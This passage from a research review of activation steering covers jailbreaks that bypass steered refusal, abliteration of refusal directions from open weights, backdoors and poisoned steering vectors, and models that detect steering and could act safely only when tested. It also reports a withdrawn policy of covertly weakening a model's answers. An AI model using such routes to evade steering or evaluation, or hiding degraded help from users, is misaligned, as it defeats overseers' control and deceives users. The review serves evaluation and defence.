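A developer who switches to another model also has to compute a new vector. Tan and colleagues found that the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in Llama and Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on ordinary questions and 0.59 with changed instructions. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the behaviours, and the size of the effect can still differ between models. In FaithSteer-BENCH, CAA raised the control score for refusal by 0.16 in Gemma 7B but by only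 0.04 in Qwen.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison of models, testing three methods related to concept vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families. One method, DoLa, contrasts the predictions of a model's later and earlier layers. The other two, function vectors and task vectors, extract a representation of a task, such as translating a word, from a prompt with worked examples and transfer it to a prompt without them. Many of the models showed no improvement, and some got worse. Because the study didn't test concept vectors themselves, its results don't show how often an honesty or refusal vector would fail in a new model. But the original studies of the three methods had covered only a handful of models each, as most studies of concept vectors still do.

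## Adversarial inputs and models that resist steering

Nobody designed the prompts in those tests to defeat a steering vector. How an attacker could defeat one depends on what they can access.

| Who | What they can change | How this could defeat steering |
|---|---|---|
| A user | The prompt | Finding inputs on which the steered model misbehaves |
| Someone who holds the weights | The weights and the program that runs them | Leaving the vector out or adding an opposing one |
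| Whoever trained the model | The training data | Building in a behaviour that the vector doesn't reach |
| The model itself | Its own text and its later layers' computations | Recovering from the push while it continues |

### Jailbreaks after steering against over-refusal

A user can't alter activations directly, but every prompt influences them. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to refuse fewer harmless requests. They then checked the models' general ability and their replies to plainly harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak attached.

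They compared five methods, using 256 examples to compute each direction and 100 to tune it. To protect refusal, they included harmful requests with refusals among the examples of good behaviour. They also chose the strength that maximised the share of alarming but harmless requests answered minus the share of harmful ones answered. For the jailbreak test, they combined each of 25 jailbreak prompts with each of 100 harmful requests, for 2,500 inputs. A classifier scored the replies for harm, and the table shows the safety scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 8B. The familiar set of harmless requests comes from the same source as the training examples.

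| Method | Harmless requests answered, familiar set | Harmless requests answered, new set | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 84% | 43% | 97 | 55 |
| Difference of means | 92% | 58% | 93 | 27 |
| Probe | 94% | 75% | 87 | 25 |
| Learned vector | 88% | 22% | 98 | 36 |
| Probe and learned vector combined | 89% | 48% | 94 | 32 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | 93% | 100% | 94 | 30 |

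A developer who ran only the usual checks would have approved most of these settings, because knowledge and maths scores didn't fall significantly in this model and only the probe significantly reduced safety on plain harmful requests. But with jailbreaks, safety fell by 19 to 30 points from a level that was already low. It also fell by 5 to 18 points in Qwen2.5 7B, 8 to 15 in Llama 3.2 3B and 10 to 16 in Gemma 2 2B. Even partial orthogonalisation, which removes the over-refusal direction's overlap with a direction for justified refusal, didn't prevent this.

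To find out why, Goyal and Daumé compared activations at the last token in Qwen. Harmful requests with jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore also affects harmful requests with similar activations.

A refusal score like the one in the earlier example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that plain harmful requests score 1.9 on average and those with jailbreaks 0.1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that the model refuses any request scoring above zero. It then refuses 97% of the plain requests and 54% of those with jailbreaks. Lowering every score by 0.8 reduces these shares to 86% and 24%, which is almost what the probe did to Llama's safety scores. The other four methods lowered safety scores less on plain requests but nearly as much on those with jailbreaks,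 so lowering every refusal score by the same amount doesn't fully explain their results.

Larger gains in answering harmless requests often came with larger losses under jailbreaks. But with the learned vector, Llama got worse at both, refusing more of the new harmless requests and losing 19 points under jailbreaks.

Goyal and Daumé found a similar pattern when they steered models to follow a supplied text that contradicted what the models had learned. The steered models still answered well without a text, but irrelevant or misleading texts distracted them more than before steering. Tuning the vector on known jailbreaks might help, though the researchers doubt it would protect against new ones. Conditional steering could have the same weakness if a jailbreak also hides the harm from the test that decides when to steer.

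### Access to the weights

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights doesn't need a jailbreak. Steering is an extra step in the program that runs the model, so they can delete it. They can also remove the refusal direction from the weights. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with "abliterated" in their names, a term for open models stripped of their refusal direction. Some of these have millions of downloads. Steering can therefore restrain users only while the developer controls the program that runs the model.

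Researchers often cite how easy such attacks are as evidence that safety training is brittle in general. If they were right, this brittleness would also matter for closed models, whose users can only write prompts.

### States that steering reaches and prompts do not

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, argue against this inference with a theorem. A function is surjective if it reaches every point in its target space, and the function here maps prompts to activations. A model has a finite vocabulary and a finite context window, so there are finitely many prompts, and their activations form a finite set of points in a continuous space. The theorem states that steering almost surely moves an activation to a point that no prompt produces exactly.

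For one steered prompt and one candidate prompt, the proof uses the squared distance

*g*(*Θ*) = |*h*′(*Θ*) − (*h*(*Θ*) + *v*(*Θ*))|²

where *Θ* stands for the model's weights, *h* + *v* is the steered activation and *h*′ is the candidate prompt's ordinary activation. The two match exactly when *g* is zero. If the feed-forward networks use suitably smooth functions, *g* is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as sin *x* is zero only at isolated points. It is therefore enough to find one choice of weights for which the activations differ, and Mishra and colleagues construct one.

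Under the theorem's assumptions, randomly initialised weights have zero probability of producing a match, and an earlier result extends this to weights after a finite number of training steps. The theorem covers random vectors and difference-of-means vectors computed from at least two texts per group. Someone could build a vector that forces a match at one token, but the match almost surely fails at the next.

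An exact match is a very strict standard. The theorem would also hold for a steering vector a billionth of the usual length, which would leave the text unchanged. A prompt could come close enough to a steered activation to have the same effect, and quite different activations can lead to the same reply. So the theorem doesn't rule out a prompt that produces the steered behaviour, although the paper sometimes says it does. The theorem also assumes exact numbers, while computers round them.

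The paper's experiments give some evidence about how far steered activations are from those that prompts produce. They used three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, and vectors that either removed refusal or gave the model an "evil" persona. A search program tried every token in the vocabulary at each position, looking for the one that produced a given activation. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but found no match for steered activations, even at the first token. The nearest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, which produced ordinary replies.

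This search assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original. To test longer prompts, the researchers put up to 64 worked examples in front of a request. With enough examples, the model stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones.

A safety test should measure vulnerability to prompts and vulnerability to steering separately. Llama 3 8B complied with 93% of harmful requests under a simple text-based attack and 99% under steering. A version trained to withstand disturbed activations never complied under the text-based attack, but it still complied 91% of the time under steering. Resisting steering doesn't prove that a model resists prompts either, because a jailbreak may work through internal states that no known steering vector produces. Still, both attacks succeeded at least 77% of the time on the other six of the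 seven models tested, so finding one vulnerability is a good reason to look for the other.

### Backdoors built in during training

Anyone who trains a model can give it a backdoor that only a trigger activates. Abliterated models are an obvious place to hide one, because individuals upload most of them and abliteration itself changes the weights. A difference from the original model's weights therefore doesn't reveal the backdoor.

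Harabor and colleagues ran the experiment described earlier because of this risk, and only a direction built from the trigger did better than random directions. The 16 models had up to 8 billion parameters, and no single push switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. Multiple-choice tests could miss this damage, since a model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a good answer.

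Geometry may partly explain why the right direction matters so much. In Llama 3.1 8B, an activation has 4,096 entries, and the dot product of two random unit vectors with that many entries typically has a size of about 0.016. If a backdoor depends on the projection onto a trigger direction, a push of length 1 against that direction lowers the projection by 1. A push in a random direction would need a length of about 64 to change the projection as much, which would probably ruin the text, and half the time it would raise the projection instead.

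A defender could try to find the trigger first. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner for this. Backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor, so the scanner extracts some of this text. It also looks for distinctive patterns that appear in the output probabilities and attention when the trigger is present.

Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assumed that the defender knows the harmful action but not what triggers it. They learned steering vectors that caused the action, then compared these with sparse autoencoder features to identify the trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2028. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The benchmark *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques flagged the poisoned models,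 but none reliably revealed the backdoors. A developer might therefore learn that a model is compromised without learning which direction to steer against.

Attackers can also compromise the steering vector itself. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* shows that whoever supplies the example texts used to compute the vector can make it weaken the model's refusals while it still works as intended on harmless prompts.

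### Self-correction during steering

A model can also recover from steering without anyone attacking it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering every token towards an unrelated topic. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered towards body positions. It wrote about standing and sitting, said it had made a mistake and then explained probability. A judge model gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

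The researchers call this endogenous steering resistance, meaning that the resistance comes from within the model. They tuned each vector so that first attempts scored about 30, and counted a case only if the model explicitly started again and improved. Llama 3.3 70B did this in 3.8% of about 4,900 steered replies. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, stayed below 1%. No model started again in 7,892 replies without steering. Vectors from contrasting Wikipedia texts gave a similar rate of 3.6% in the large model, so the effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoder features.

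The model seems able to restart just from reading its own text, without detecting the change to its activations. When the researchers gave the unsteered model the off-topic beginning of a reply, it started again in 7–13.5% of cases, and those restarts improved the reply about 95% of the time. In the matched comparison, keeping steering active made restarts rarer (2–3%) and less likely to improve the reply (about 50%).

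It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic after a restart while the vector continues to push it away. The researchers used 447 cases of self-correction to compare steered continuations from different starting points. The continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no text before them, 30.4 after ordinary on-topic text and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic context explains about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from processes inside the model.

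Experiments with sparse autoencoder features provide some evidence that internal processes contribute to self-correction. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero lowered the rate of successful correction from 3.8% to 2.8%, while setting comparable random features to zero didn't lower it. But the 26 features are a mixed group, and the researchers don't claim to have found a monitoring circuit.

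An instruction to return to the subject after drifting raised the rate of successful correction to 14.8%. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also made restarts more common, but each restart was no more likely to succeed.

This resistance could protect a model against hostile steering, but it could interfere with a safety vector. The evidence so far covers only steering toward irrelevant topics. If off-topic text is the main trigger, a vector for honesty may cause few restarts because an honest answer stays on the subject. The measure also counts only recoveries that are explicit in the model's output, so 3.8% isn't an estimate of all resistance. Later layers may counteract weak steering without any explicit sign in the output, as Finlayson and colleagues' work on activation basins suggests.

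### Models trained to notice steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (*Steering Awareness*, 2025) trained seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report whether someone had added a vector and which concept it represented. They trained the models with LoRA, using vectors for 500 concepts and examples with random noise, no vector or a prompt suggesting the wrong concept. They tested the models on 121 new concepts.

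After training, the best model, Qwen2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the added vectors, up from 7.9%, and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3% of the vectors. None of the seven models gave a false alarm in the main test's clean trials, but Gemma 2 9B gave false alarms 4–6% of the time in a separate test of token positions.

Detection depends on how large the push is compared with the normal variation of activations in that direction. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 1 and a detector has a 1% false alarm rate. It would catch 9% of pushes of size 1, 37% of pushes of size 2 and 95% of pushes of size 4. In Gemma, detection also rose steeply with steering strength, from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

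The trained models missed some changes to their activations. After training on CAA vectors, Gemma detected 91% of vectors from a logistic probe, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 with the CAA vectors. It detected only 1% of first principal components, whose similarity was 0.29, although all the vectors had the same length.

Noticing a steering vector didn't help the models resist it. The researchers steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions. For all five, the version trained to detect steering gave the targeted wrong answer more often than the original. In Gemma, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of this increase is less worrying because, under strong steering, the original models often wrote nonsense, which didn't count as the targeted answer, while the trained ones stayed fluent.

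Even without steering, the training also raised Qwen2.5 32B's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%. It lowered Gemma's accuracy from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on a maths benchmark. These results don't show that detection itself makes a model easier to steer, because the fine-tuning changed so much else.

### Noticing steering or noticing something unusual

A correct report of steering doesn't prove that a model can inspect its own activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes this objection to a 2025 experiment by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into them, and the models detected some of the injected vectors. But the experiment had only steered and normal trials, so a model that detected only that something was unusual would have given the same answers as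 one that detected the change to its activations.

Singh and colleagues added a third condition, in which they prompted the model to be obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. As in the original result, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected some injected vectors with few false alarms, but they also often described the obsessive prompts as injections. When the researchers offered "manipulated prompt" as an answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no manipulation. These results are consistent with the models detecting a general irregularity, though they don't prove that the models lack access to their internal states.

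The objection applies less directly to the models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained, because Singh and colleagues deliberately tested models without such training. A model couldn't identify the added concept from a general sense of irregularity, and trained Gemma correctly rejected random noise of the same length 94% of the time. But the tests with misleading text always included an added vector, so they don't show whether an obsessive prompt alone would cause a false alarm. Singh and colleagues expect that training could teach models to distinguish an added vector from such a prompt, but they argue that even this wouldn't prove introspection. A simple rule that flags unusually long activations could detect steering without representing anything about the model's own states.

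### Control over a model that notices steering

For control, whether detection changes behaviour matters more than whether it counts as introspection. Safety tests that use steering are the most vulnerable to such changes. Mishra and colleagues cite tests of a Claude 4.5 model in which Anthropic used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being evaluated. Unsafe behaviour was near zero in standard tests but reached 8% in one steered trial. A steered test is informative only if the model doesn't recognise the steering as another sign that it is being tested.

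Suppose a model acts harmfully in 20% of cases when nothing suggests a test. If it detects the steering 95% of the time and then behaves well, testers will see harm in only 1% of cases. Fonseca Rivera and Africa therefore warn that steering-based evaluations may be reliable only for a limited time.

A vector that is always on is less exposed to this problem, because detecting it doesn't tell the model whether it is being tested. The model would have to counteract the vector as well as detect it. This could be simple in principle, since a later layer that recognised *αv* could subtract it. The models trained to detect steering didn't learn to do this, but their training rewarded only accurate reports. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that resistance would need its own training objective, such as giving correct answers despite an added vector. McKenzie and colleagues likewise propose training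 a model while steering it. If a safety vector lowered the model's reward, a developer who continued training with it switched on could accidentally encourage the model to resist it.

Keeping the vector out of training would reduce that risk. A developer could also compute it with a method whose directions the model hasn't learned to detect. But the first principal components that escaped detection were also far from the CAA directions, and an undetected vector is useful only if it still controls the behaviour.

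## Testing a steered model before deployment

A developer who tries many layers and strengths will find some that look good by chance, and retesting them on the same questions won't reveal this. The developer can get a more reliable result by first fixing the operating point (the exact vector, layer and strength that users will get) and then testing it on questions that weren't used to choose it.

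### Choosing a strength within a capability budget

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) describes a testing protocol for CAA. The developer first sets a capability budget, which is the most accuracy the model may lose, in percentage points. The developer then looks for the largest change in behaviour that stays within that budget.

The first step is to divide the data. For sycophancy, Raj used 900 contrast pairs to compute the vector, 300 questions to choose the layer and strength, and another 300 for the final test. Raj measured capability with MMLU, the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. Each benchmark was split into questions for choosing the strength and questions for the final test.

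The developer then chooses the layer based only on behavioural gain, which is the change in the average probability that the model gives to the target answer. Raj tried strengths of 1 and −1 at every layer, then nine strengths from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around the best one. Raj chose the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions.

Only after that does capability come in. For each strength at the chosen layer, Raj computed

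worst-case loss = the largest value, over the three benchmarks, of −LCB(steered accuracy − unsteered accuracy)

where LCB is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. Suppose that at a strength of 1, accuracy falls by 0.9 points on MMLU, 1.2 on ARC-Challenge and 0.3 on HellaSwag, and that the confidence intervals extend to losses of 1.9, 2.4 and 1.3 points. The worst-case loss is then 2.4 points, twice the largest loss actually measured.

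The developer picks the strength with the largest gain among those whose worst-case loss fits the budget. In this invented example, each of three budgets leads to a different choice:

| Strength | Behavioural gain | Worst-case loss | Chosen with a budget of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 points | 0.8 points | 1 point |
| 1 | 9 points | 2.4 points | 3 points |
| 1.5 | 12 points | 4.6 points | 5 points |

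A strength of zero is always among the candidates, so the protocol can also end with an unsteered model.

Finally, the developer freezes the setting and measures it on the unused questions. The setting passes if the lower confidence limit of the gain is above zero and the worst-case loss is again within the budget. If the strength of 1 had a worst-case loss of 3.3 points on the new questions, it would fail the 3-point budget. The developer could not then switch to 0.5 and claim a pass, because choosing again after seeing the results would turn the final test into another round of tuning.

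With this order, the developer chooses the layer before testing capability, so they would miss a layer that has a slightly smaller effect but does much less damage to capability.

### How many settings survived

Raj applied the protocol to seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gave 56 cases. With a 1-point budget, the protocol left the model unsteered in 32 cases, and 9 of the other 24 settings passed the final test (37.5%). With a 3-point budget, 40 of 55 settings passed (72.7%), and with a 5-point budget, 43 of 56 passed (76.8%). Across all 56 cases, including the unsteered ones, the protocol found a usable setting 16% of the time with a 1-point budget and 71% of the time with a 3-point budget.

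The behavioural effect was stable. Across the 109 distinct settings, the average gain was 12.5 points on the questions used to choose settings and 12.4 on the new ones. With the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect, so nearly all the failures were due to lost capability.

Some of those failures may be noise, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering changes 6% of the answers on 1,500 questions, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Accuracy stays the same, but the lower confidence limit on the change in accuracy is more than 1 point below zero, so the setting fails. A setting that only just passed a noisy first round may also have been lucky, and will often do worse in the next one. A developer who needs a tight budget therefore needs many more questions, because halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many.

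### Abilities and domains outside the budget

The budget limits losses only on the benchmarks it includes. Raj took the settings chosen with the 3-point budget and tested them on GSM8K, a maths benchmark that wasn't used to choose them. Accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average. The confidence interval excluded zero in only 14 of the 56 conditions, but the other 42 don't show that maths accuracy was unaffected, because each test had just 64 questions. For example, if 13 answers became wrong and 7 became right, accuracy would fall by about 9 points, but the interval would run from a loss of 23 to a gain of 4. The benchmarks in the budget score a single choice, so they may have missed errors that build up over the steps of a solution.

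Perplexity on Wikipedia text also rose, by 6.63% on average. The increase followed the relative dose closely, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

A vector's effect can also shrink outside the subject it came from. Raj computed sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. In the nine conditions where the vector had a clear effect in its own domain, a median of 46.5% of that effect carried over. The share varied widely, with one effect reversing in Mistral and another more than doubling in Qwen. Hallucination vectors transferred better to TruthfulQA, shifting results in the intended direction in seven of eight conditions.

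Side effects on other behaviours need direct tests too. Raj steered each of the seven behaviours at a relative dose of 0.2 and measured the other six. The cosine similarity between two behaviours' vectors had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the effect of steering one behaviour on the other. Cosine similarity predicted changes in refusal much better in the JailbreakBench audit, but Raj's results suggest that a developer can't use it to decide which side effects to leave untested.

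### Controls and what each one rules out

A setting can pass all of these tests even if the concept isn't what changed the behaviour. The behaviour may be so unstable that any push would change it. In Luikham's deception tests, for example, random vectors removed fabrications. To check for this, Raj compared each of the 109 settings with 60 control vectors, 20 of each of three kinds.

Steering with random vectors of the same length tests whether the learned vector's effect comes from its length alone. This is a weak control because a random direction may hardly change the output, so a learned vector could outperform it simply by disrupting the model more.

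The second control therefore matches disruption instead of length. On prompts unrelated to the behaviour, the tester compares the next-token probabilities without steering, *p*, and with steering, *q*:

KL divergence = Σ *p*(token) × log(*p*(token) / *q*(token))

If two tokens each have a probability of 50% and steering changes these to 71% and 29%, the divergence is about 0.10. The tester scales each random vector until its average divergence matches the steering vector's. If the steering vector still has the larger effect on the target behaviour, general disruption can't explain the difference.

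For the third control, the tester reverses the subtraction in each contrast pair with probability one half, then recomputes the vector. The texts and the procedure stay the same, but the labels are now random. This control tests whether the effect depends on which text in each pair shows the behaviour.

The learned vectors gained 12.4 points on average, while the three kinds of control stayed close to zero. The learned vector beat the 97.5th percentile of the equal-length controls at 96% of settings, of the controls with matched disruption at 84%, and of the shuffled controls at 72%. These percentiles are rough because there were only 20 controls of each kind.

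In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found a reason why shuffled vectors are the hardest to outperform. Suppose two contrast pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), which average to the real vector, (3, 0). Randomly assigning signs to the differences before averaging gives (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The first is identical to the real vector and the second is its exact opposite. With many pairs, exact copies become rare, but if the differences all point in similar directions, the shuffled average still tends to lie close to that line. Adding pairs makes the shuffled average shorter, but rescaling it to the real vector's length undoes this. The problem should be worst for the best vectors, because steering was also more reliable in Braun and colleagues' experiments when the pairs agreed closely.

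In one test of a steering vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, all controls were matched on disruption. A quarter of the 320 shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector. Four had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had similarities above 0.80. Failing to beat shuffled vectors is therefore weak evidence against a steering vector unless the tester also reports how similar they are to it.

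A vector that outperforms random vectors may also be only loosely related to the best direction for the concept, because many directions can produce much of the same effect. In the same experiment, ordinary random vectors produced 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average, and control vectors with a similarity of about 0.3 to the real vector produced 73%. The vector's sign did matter, since reversing it changed the effect from 4.23 to −3.90. These results cover only one behaviour at one layer of one model.

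### Cases that need no correction

A vector that always pushes the model towards one answer can pass all of these controls, because it too is a specific, learned direction. Testing the steered model on questions that the unsteered model already answers correctly can expose such a vector.

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, asked models whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. Llama 3.2 1B correctly answered that "Alice is a friend of Bob" implies "Bob is a friend of Alice", but it also answered that Alice being married to Bob implies she is married to herself. It missed every contradiction in the test. Adding a steering vector at a late layer, only on the contradiction problems, raised accuracy on them to 100% with no side effects.

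Applying the same vector to every problem lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% on the implications the model had handled well, because the model now called them contradictions. The model's successes on contradictions had all been answers of "contradiction", so the difference between successes and failures was mostly the difference between two labels. Just raising the probability of that label gave the same results on other reasoning tests. An unrelated test, such as trivia, would have missed the problem because its answers don't use the label.

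Their diagnostic has four steps:

1. Find related problems on which the unsteered model scores at least 95%.
2. Steer on all of them, without switching the vector off where it isn't needed.
3. Count the correct answers that became the target label.
4. Treat the vector as a label push if accuracy collapses in that way.

An equivalent test for sycophancy includes users who are right, as Buchan's did. SteerCheck used 64 science facts, each with one prompt in which the user stated a falsehood and one in which the user stated the fact. Two models and two scoring methods gave four comparisons. Steering improved the score in all four when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three when the user was right, so the vector was at least partly making the model disagree with the user. Only Qwen passed both tests, and only when the model scored complete answer options.

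### Multiple choice and free text

Testing written replies reversed the results. Three people rated replies to the same 64 pairs of prompts. The steered DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which had failed on answer options, stated the correct fact 17 points more often when the user was wrong and did no worse when the user was right. Qwen, which had passed on answer options, improved by less than 2 points when the user was wrong. The replies were only 64 tokens long, so this was a limited test of free text.

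Raj found a similar gap when using the settings chosen on two-option questions under the 3-point budget. The four models answered 24 open-ended prompts per behaviour, and another model rated each reply for that behaviour from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

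Sycophancy rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering. Refusal fell as expected but didn't rise when it should have, and hallucination rose slightly with steering in either direction.

The free-text tests also showed that Llama 3.1 was still generating text after 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts when Raj steered it away from refusal, and on 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. Raj left these prompts out of the ratings, so the table understates the damage. A two-option test could not have detected the unfinished replies, because it ends after one token.

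The format of a question can even suppress the behaviour being tested. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked each question with and without the answer options. The models answered almost every question when given the options, including those they refused most of the time without them.

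The instruction to reply with only a letter was the main cause. On questions that Llama usually refused, adding this instruction cut the probability of starting a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05. The effect was the same with three different wordings, and in either the system prompt or the user's message. A sentence saying that one option was correct left much of the refusal in place.

Asking for a one-letter answer changed Llama's activations as well as its output. At layer 11, their cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for the open-ended questions and under 0.04 for the multiple-choice versions, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Switching off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letter raised Llama's probability of refusing from under 1% to only about 5%, and it didn't restore refusal in Qwen at all. Competition from these heads therefore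 explains only part of the drop in refusals.

In one check, Epifantsev and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama. Refusals became less likely in free text, but the probability of the correct letter on multiple-choice questions hardly changed. A developer who looked only at the letters would have concluded that the intervention did nothing. Refusal tests for CAA differ somewhat because they offer refusing as an option, but choosing a description of a refusal still isn't the same as refusing. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend pairing multiple-choice safety scores with open-ended tests.

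### The reliability of model judges

When a test produces hundreds of free-text replies, another model usually scores them. Raj used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, without telling it which model had written each reply or whether that model was steered. This prevents the judge from favouring a reply because of its label, but Raj didn't compare the judge's ratings with human ones.

SteerCheck compared a Gemma judge with three human raters, and the judge failed. The raters agreed with each other almost perfectly. The researchers had required the judge to reach a macro-F1 of at least 0.80, but it scored 0.562. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the categories. The judge got nothing right in at least one of the main categories, so the researchers based their main conclusions on the human ratings. This result shows only that one judge was unreliable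 on one task, and a stronger judge might well have passed.

The judge's errors mostly make an effect look smaller if they are equally common with and without steering, but they are more dangerous if steering changes how often they occur. Suppose 40% of replies are sycophantic both before and after steering, but the steered text is more garbled, so the judge detects 60% of the sycophantic replies instead of 90%. The measured rate falls from 36% to 24%, and the vector appears to have removed a third of the sycophancy when it removed none. A sample of human ratings should therefore include both steered and unsteered replies, and the developer should calculate the judge's error rates separately for each.

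### Self-reports and behaviour

Asking a steered model about itself takes less effort than judging its replies, but Kocielnik and colleagues found that its answers do little to predict its behavior. They gave the models two gambling games, in which the player keeps turning over cards or pumping up a balloon for a larger reward and risks losing it, and two questionnaires, one on personality and one on willingness to take risks. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average for random vectors.

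Steering vectors built from descriptions of personality traits, such as thrill-seeking, changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and test, but changed behaviour in none of 40. Vectors built from the model's own choices in games changed behaviour in all 16 combinations, but affected questionnaire answers only weakly. Stronger steering didn't remove this difference between answers and behaviour.

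Steering vectors made from direct instructions to take or avoid risks seemed to change the model's behaviour, but much of that effect came from cues about quantity. For example, "flip as many cards as possible" is an instruction to take risks, but also to choose a large number. After researchers removed such cues from the vectors, 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

The researchers also deliberately set the model's words against its actions by adding one vector that raised risk-taking and another that lowered reported risk-taking, or the reverse. Words and actions then pointed in opposite directions in 69–89% of cases, depending on the model.

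A behavioural test can also mislead if its task differs from the one the model will perform in deployment. Steering vectors derived from models' own choices kept only 7% of their effect when researchers switched from one game to another. A developer who wants a cautious trading agent should therefore test it on trades.

### What developers' own documents show

Anthropic's documents from 2025 and 2026 describe steering mainly as a tool for auditing models before release. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card of September 2025 has a section on evaluation awareness. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic found that features related to it became more active during training, and steered the model along them. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, includes steering with emotion vectors. Steering towards positive emotions made destructive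 actions more common, and steering towards negative ones made them rarer.

The one documented exception is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released for general use in June 2026. The original system card, which Willison (2026) quotes, described a safeguard against requests for help with building competing frontier models. The safeguard would make the model less effective without telling the user, through methods such as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

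*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that researchers objected and Anthropic withdrew the policy within 48 hours. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that such requests have fallen back to an Opus model since 11 June. The original wording lists steering vectors as one of several methods, so it doesn't establish that any user received a steered reply. If any did, ordinary benchmarks would probably not have detected it, because they rarely include requests for help with training a frontier model.

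The same card has sections on suppressing the model's representations of being evaluated and on steering against its awareness of being graded. By November 2026, Anthropic's internal readings linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Steering can help answer that question, but only with the same controls as any other use, since steering in a random direction might also make a model behave worse.

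Public demonstrations are a third use. Ramp Labs has put online a model steered towards expense management, which compares changes in the weather to reimbursement cycles. The demonstration is meant to show this damage to the model's answers. None of these documents describes a general-purpose commercial model that currently runs with a steering vector to make it more honest, safer or more positive, but they come mostly from a single company, and a developer could use one without saying so.

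### An ordered list of tests

The early tests are cheap and can rule out a vector before the later ones, which need people or realistic tasks.

1. Write down the target behaviour and the capability budget, and set aside the final test questions before computing the vector. Otherwise the final score may reflect a lucky search.
2. Freeze the operating point and measure it on the unused questions, input by input. This reveals gains that don't last and anti-steering that the average hides.
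3. Measure the protected benchmarks again, then add tasks outside the budget, including multi-step maths. SteerScope, from Yang and colleagues, offers a wider set. These tests find losses that the budget didn't cover.
4. Compare the vector with random vectors matched on disruption and with shuffled ones, and report their similarity to it. An effect that any push would produce fails here.
5. Add cases in which the unsteered model is already right, such as users with correct beliefs and harmless requests. A vector for general disagreement, general refusal or a single label will do harm on them.
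6. Keep the strength fixed while changing the wording, language and subject, as FaithSteer-BENCH does for wording and language. This exposes a setting that works only in the format used to tune it.
7. Have people rate a sample of steered and unsteered replies, and compare the model judge with them. Scoring errors can otherwise look like a steering effect.
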